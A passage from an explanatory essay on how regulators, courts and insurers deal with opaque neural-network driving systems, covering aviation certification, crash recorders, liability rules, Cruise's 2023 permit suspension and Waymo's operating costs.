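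US federal law requires less in advance. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and none of those standards tests how an automated system makes driving decisions. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes, investigates suspected defects and can order recalls.

In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving after four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian, in conditions such as sun glare and fog. A year later it opened another, covering about 2.9 million cars, after reports that the system had run red lights and entered opposing lanes. NHTSA can establish such patterns from videos, complaints and vehicle data without interpreting the system's neural network.

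States decide whether driverless cars may carry passengers. In March 2026 Tesla still lacked the permits for a fully driverless service in California, according to Liberal.gr, while it was already giving rides in Austin, Texas. Tesla's software is equally hard to interpret in both states, so the difference must come from state rules or from Tesla's decisions about where to apply.

In China, companies have so far worked under local permits and pilot schemes. In December 2025 the industry ministry conditionally approved two Level 3 car models for specified roads. The ministry is also preparing a mandatory national standard for Levels 3 and 4, based on the UN rules (Xinhua, *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems*, 2026). *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026) reports that the draft was complete and awaiting approval by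 late June. The draft sets safety baselines for each level of automation, adds standard test scenarios and requires better information for users, partly to keep them from trusting the systems too much.

These rules differ in who checks a car and when, but none of them makes approval depend on a readable network.

### Why aviation is stricter

Aviation shows what happens when approval does depend on tracing how software works. A conventional autopilot consists of written code, and under the industry standard DO-178C, developers of the most critical software follow roughly these steps:

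1. They write down what the system must do, such as holding a chosen altitude within a stated margin.
2. They break this into requirements that are precise enough to program.
3. They link each piece of code to the requirement it serves, and remove or justify any code that serves none.
4. They base tests on the requirements and measure whether the tests have exercised all the code.

These steps would reveal almost nothing about the highway policy. A few dozen lines of code carry out its multiplications and additions. Engineers could trace those lines to the requirement "compute the network's outputs", and a handful of traffic scenes would run them all without showing how the policy behaves in other scenes. That behaviour depends on the policy's 73,733 parameters, and nobody can say which requirement any one of them serves.

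The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore proposes a different process, called learning assurance. Developers define the conditions in which the network will operate and show that the training data represent those conditions. They then test the trained network on separate data and check that it behaves the same once installed on the aircraft's hardware. Requirements on the data and training partly replace the links between requirements and code.

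Unlike the road regulators, EASA also asks for explainability. Its 2024 concept paper says that engineers and investigators need evidence of how the system reached its outputs, while a pilot in flight needs information that is clear and timely enough to act on. The paper covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them but leaves reinforcement learning for later, so a policy like the highway agent would fall outside it. In November 2025, EASA published its first formal proposal for rules on trustworthy AI.

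So opacity can hold a technology back if the rules require traceability. Aviation authorities can require it because hand-written autopilot software already flies airliners well. If road regulators did the same, they would rule out the learned perception that every serious driverless car depends on. They would have to weigh the crashes this prevented against the crashes human drivers would cause instead, and Waymo's crash record suggests there could be many of those.

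### What people need to know after a crash

People may ask for reasons at other points besides approval. Boch, Hohma and Trauth (2022) argue that when the source of a failure is unclear, a missing explanation makes it hard to determine who had which duties. Snoswell, Fraser and Simcock (2022), in *When self-driving cars crash, who's responsible?*, similarly argue that courts and insurers need to know what is inside the black box. The amount they need to know depends on the decision they have to make.

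Suppose the follower policy enters a junction on red and hits a cyclist:

| Question | Evidence that could answer it | Does anyone have to understand the policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Did the car break the law? | The light was red and the car moved off | No |
| Should the cyclist receive compensation? | The car caused the injury | Usually not |
| Was the car defective? | Recordings, test results and design documents | Sometimes |
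| What would prevent the next crash? | The policy responds to the car ahead instead of the light | Yes, at least in part |

A data recorder is enough to answer the first question. The UN rules require vehicles to store safety-relevant data from the automated system. A May 2026 proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would have recorders keep images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. At 25 metres per second, the images from before the event would cover the last 175 metres of the approach.

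The images would show that the car ahead moved, but not that its movement caused the policy to go. Engineers could test this by rerunning the decision with the car ahead standing still, provided the company had kept the exact version of the network and all its inputs. Nobody can rerun a human driver's decision, so a well-kept record could make an opaque policy easier to investigate than a person. If the policy has a memory or uses other sensors, though, fourteen seconds of images will not be enough to rerun the decision.

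Investigators also need the authority to obtain such records. Avenoso, who directs the European Transport Safety Council, argues that Europe is allowing advanced assisted driving without matching improvements in transparency, investigation and public accountability. A more readable network would not solve this problem, because it is one of secrecy and institutions.

### Who pays when nobody can explain the crash?

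In many European countries, a vehicle's keeper or insurer must compensate victims even if nobody made a mistake, so an opaque driving policy need not delay payment. The reasons for the car's behaviour matter more when the insurer then tries to recover the money from the manufacturer, because the insurer may have to show that the car was defective. *Explanations for Lawyers* proposes research to identify which kinds of explanation lawyers need in such disputes.

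Courts can sometimes decide a case without an explanation of the network's decisions. In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla one third responsible for a 2019 crash in which a car on Autopilot killed Naibel Benavides, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had given inadequate warnings and let drivers use Autopilot on unsuitable roads. The jury needed data from the crash much more than an explanation of the network's weights. Tesla had said it could not find important data, but a specialist working for the victims recovered it from the car's computer.

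In a 2026 article in *AI and Society*, Sanchi argues for explainability as a basis of liability. A simple way to apply this idea would be to hold a company responsible for harm whenever it cannot explain what its system did. The company would then have a financial reason to keep good records and investigate its policies, and victims would no longer bear the consequences of opacity they did not choose and cannot remove.

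It is hard to decide what counts as an explanation, because a court might accept one that is plausible but false. "The car mistook the red light for green" would be false for the follower policy, even though it sounds like an honest admission. A court would have to require evidence that the explanation is faithful, such as a rerun in which changing only the light changes the action. Even a faithful explanation should not excuse a company, because knowing why a car hit someone does not make the car safe.

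The EU has chosen a rule that depends less on explanations. Its new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. If a company fails to disclose relevant evidence when a court orders it to, the court presumes the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, or the link between the defect and the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. A victim can therefore win even if the network remains opaque. Opacity becomes a financial risk for the manufacturer, which may be unable to rebut the presumption.

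### How Cruise lost its permits

The clearest case of a company losing permission to operate driverless cars had more to do with the company's candour than with the opacity of its neural networks. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her before stopping. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), adding to her severe injuries.

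California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It found that the cars were unsafe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the department, Cruise at first showed it video only up to the first stop and did not disclose the dragging. A law firm hired by Cruise later reported that employees had tried to play the full video, but that a poor internet connection had interrupted it in some meetings. The employees knew about the dragging but did not mention it aloud.

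Engineers could explain the car's behaviour. The system had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and it was programmed to leave the lane after one. Cruise changed the software in a recall of 950 cars, but the explanation did not restore confidence in the company. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, and in November 2024 it agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report. A month later, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business after spending more than $10 billion on it, citing the time and money needed to expand in an increasingly competitive market.

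A regulator that cannot inspect a network depends on what the company reports, so opacity makes dishonesty more damaging. But the missing information was video that anyone could have understood. Companies still differ in how much they disclose. In 2025, for example, Tesla asked NHTSA to keep its descriptions of robotaxi crashes confidential, while Waymo's were public.

### Money, cities and unexplained faults

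AFP attributes the slow progress of autonomous vehicles to safety concerns and development costs. It also reports that manufacturers fear differing national rules could shut a car built for one market out of another. Running a service is expensive too. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California, but 47.9% of those miles were without a rider. Hubbard suggests several possible reasons for the empty miles, including preparations for new areas and a fleet that grew faster than demand. None of them involves distrust of neural networks, although weak demand could partly reflect distrust of the cars.

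City and state politics can stop a driverless service however good its software is. In January 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed allowing commercial driverless taxis outside New York City, but she withdrew the plan the next month because it lacked support in the legislature. San Francisco officials have complained about stalled cars that police or firefighters sometimes have to deal with. Taxi drivers fear losing their jobs, and a better explanation of how a driving policy uses its camera images would not ease that fear.

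Weather restrictions and remote assistance are harder to separate from opacity. Waymo has to restrict its cars in heavy rain partly because nobody can tell from the software how it will respond to a flooded road. Its remote assistants helped stopped cars 161,824 times in California in the third quarter, or about once every 206 miles. Companies would need some of these measures even with a fully readable system, since a camera cannot see through thick fog and a car running a written program can reach a junction the program was not designed for. But if engineers knew which situations a policy would handle badly, they could set narrower restrictions and call on human help less often.

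Waymo's pause in freeway driving after the construction-zone incidents gives a rough idea of how much such uncertainty can reduce ridership. Hubbard estimates that the company's California service averaged 315,000 rides a week in June, 288,000 in July and August, and 357,000 in September as freeway access returned. The July and August shortfall was about 240,000 rides relative to June's level. Summer demand may explain part of it, and Waymo has not disclosed whether the fault lay in a learned network. Even if opacity caused the entire shortfall, it would have reduced rides by about 9% for two months.
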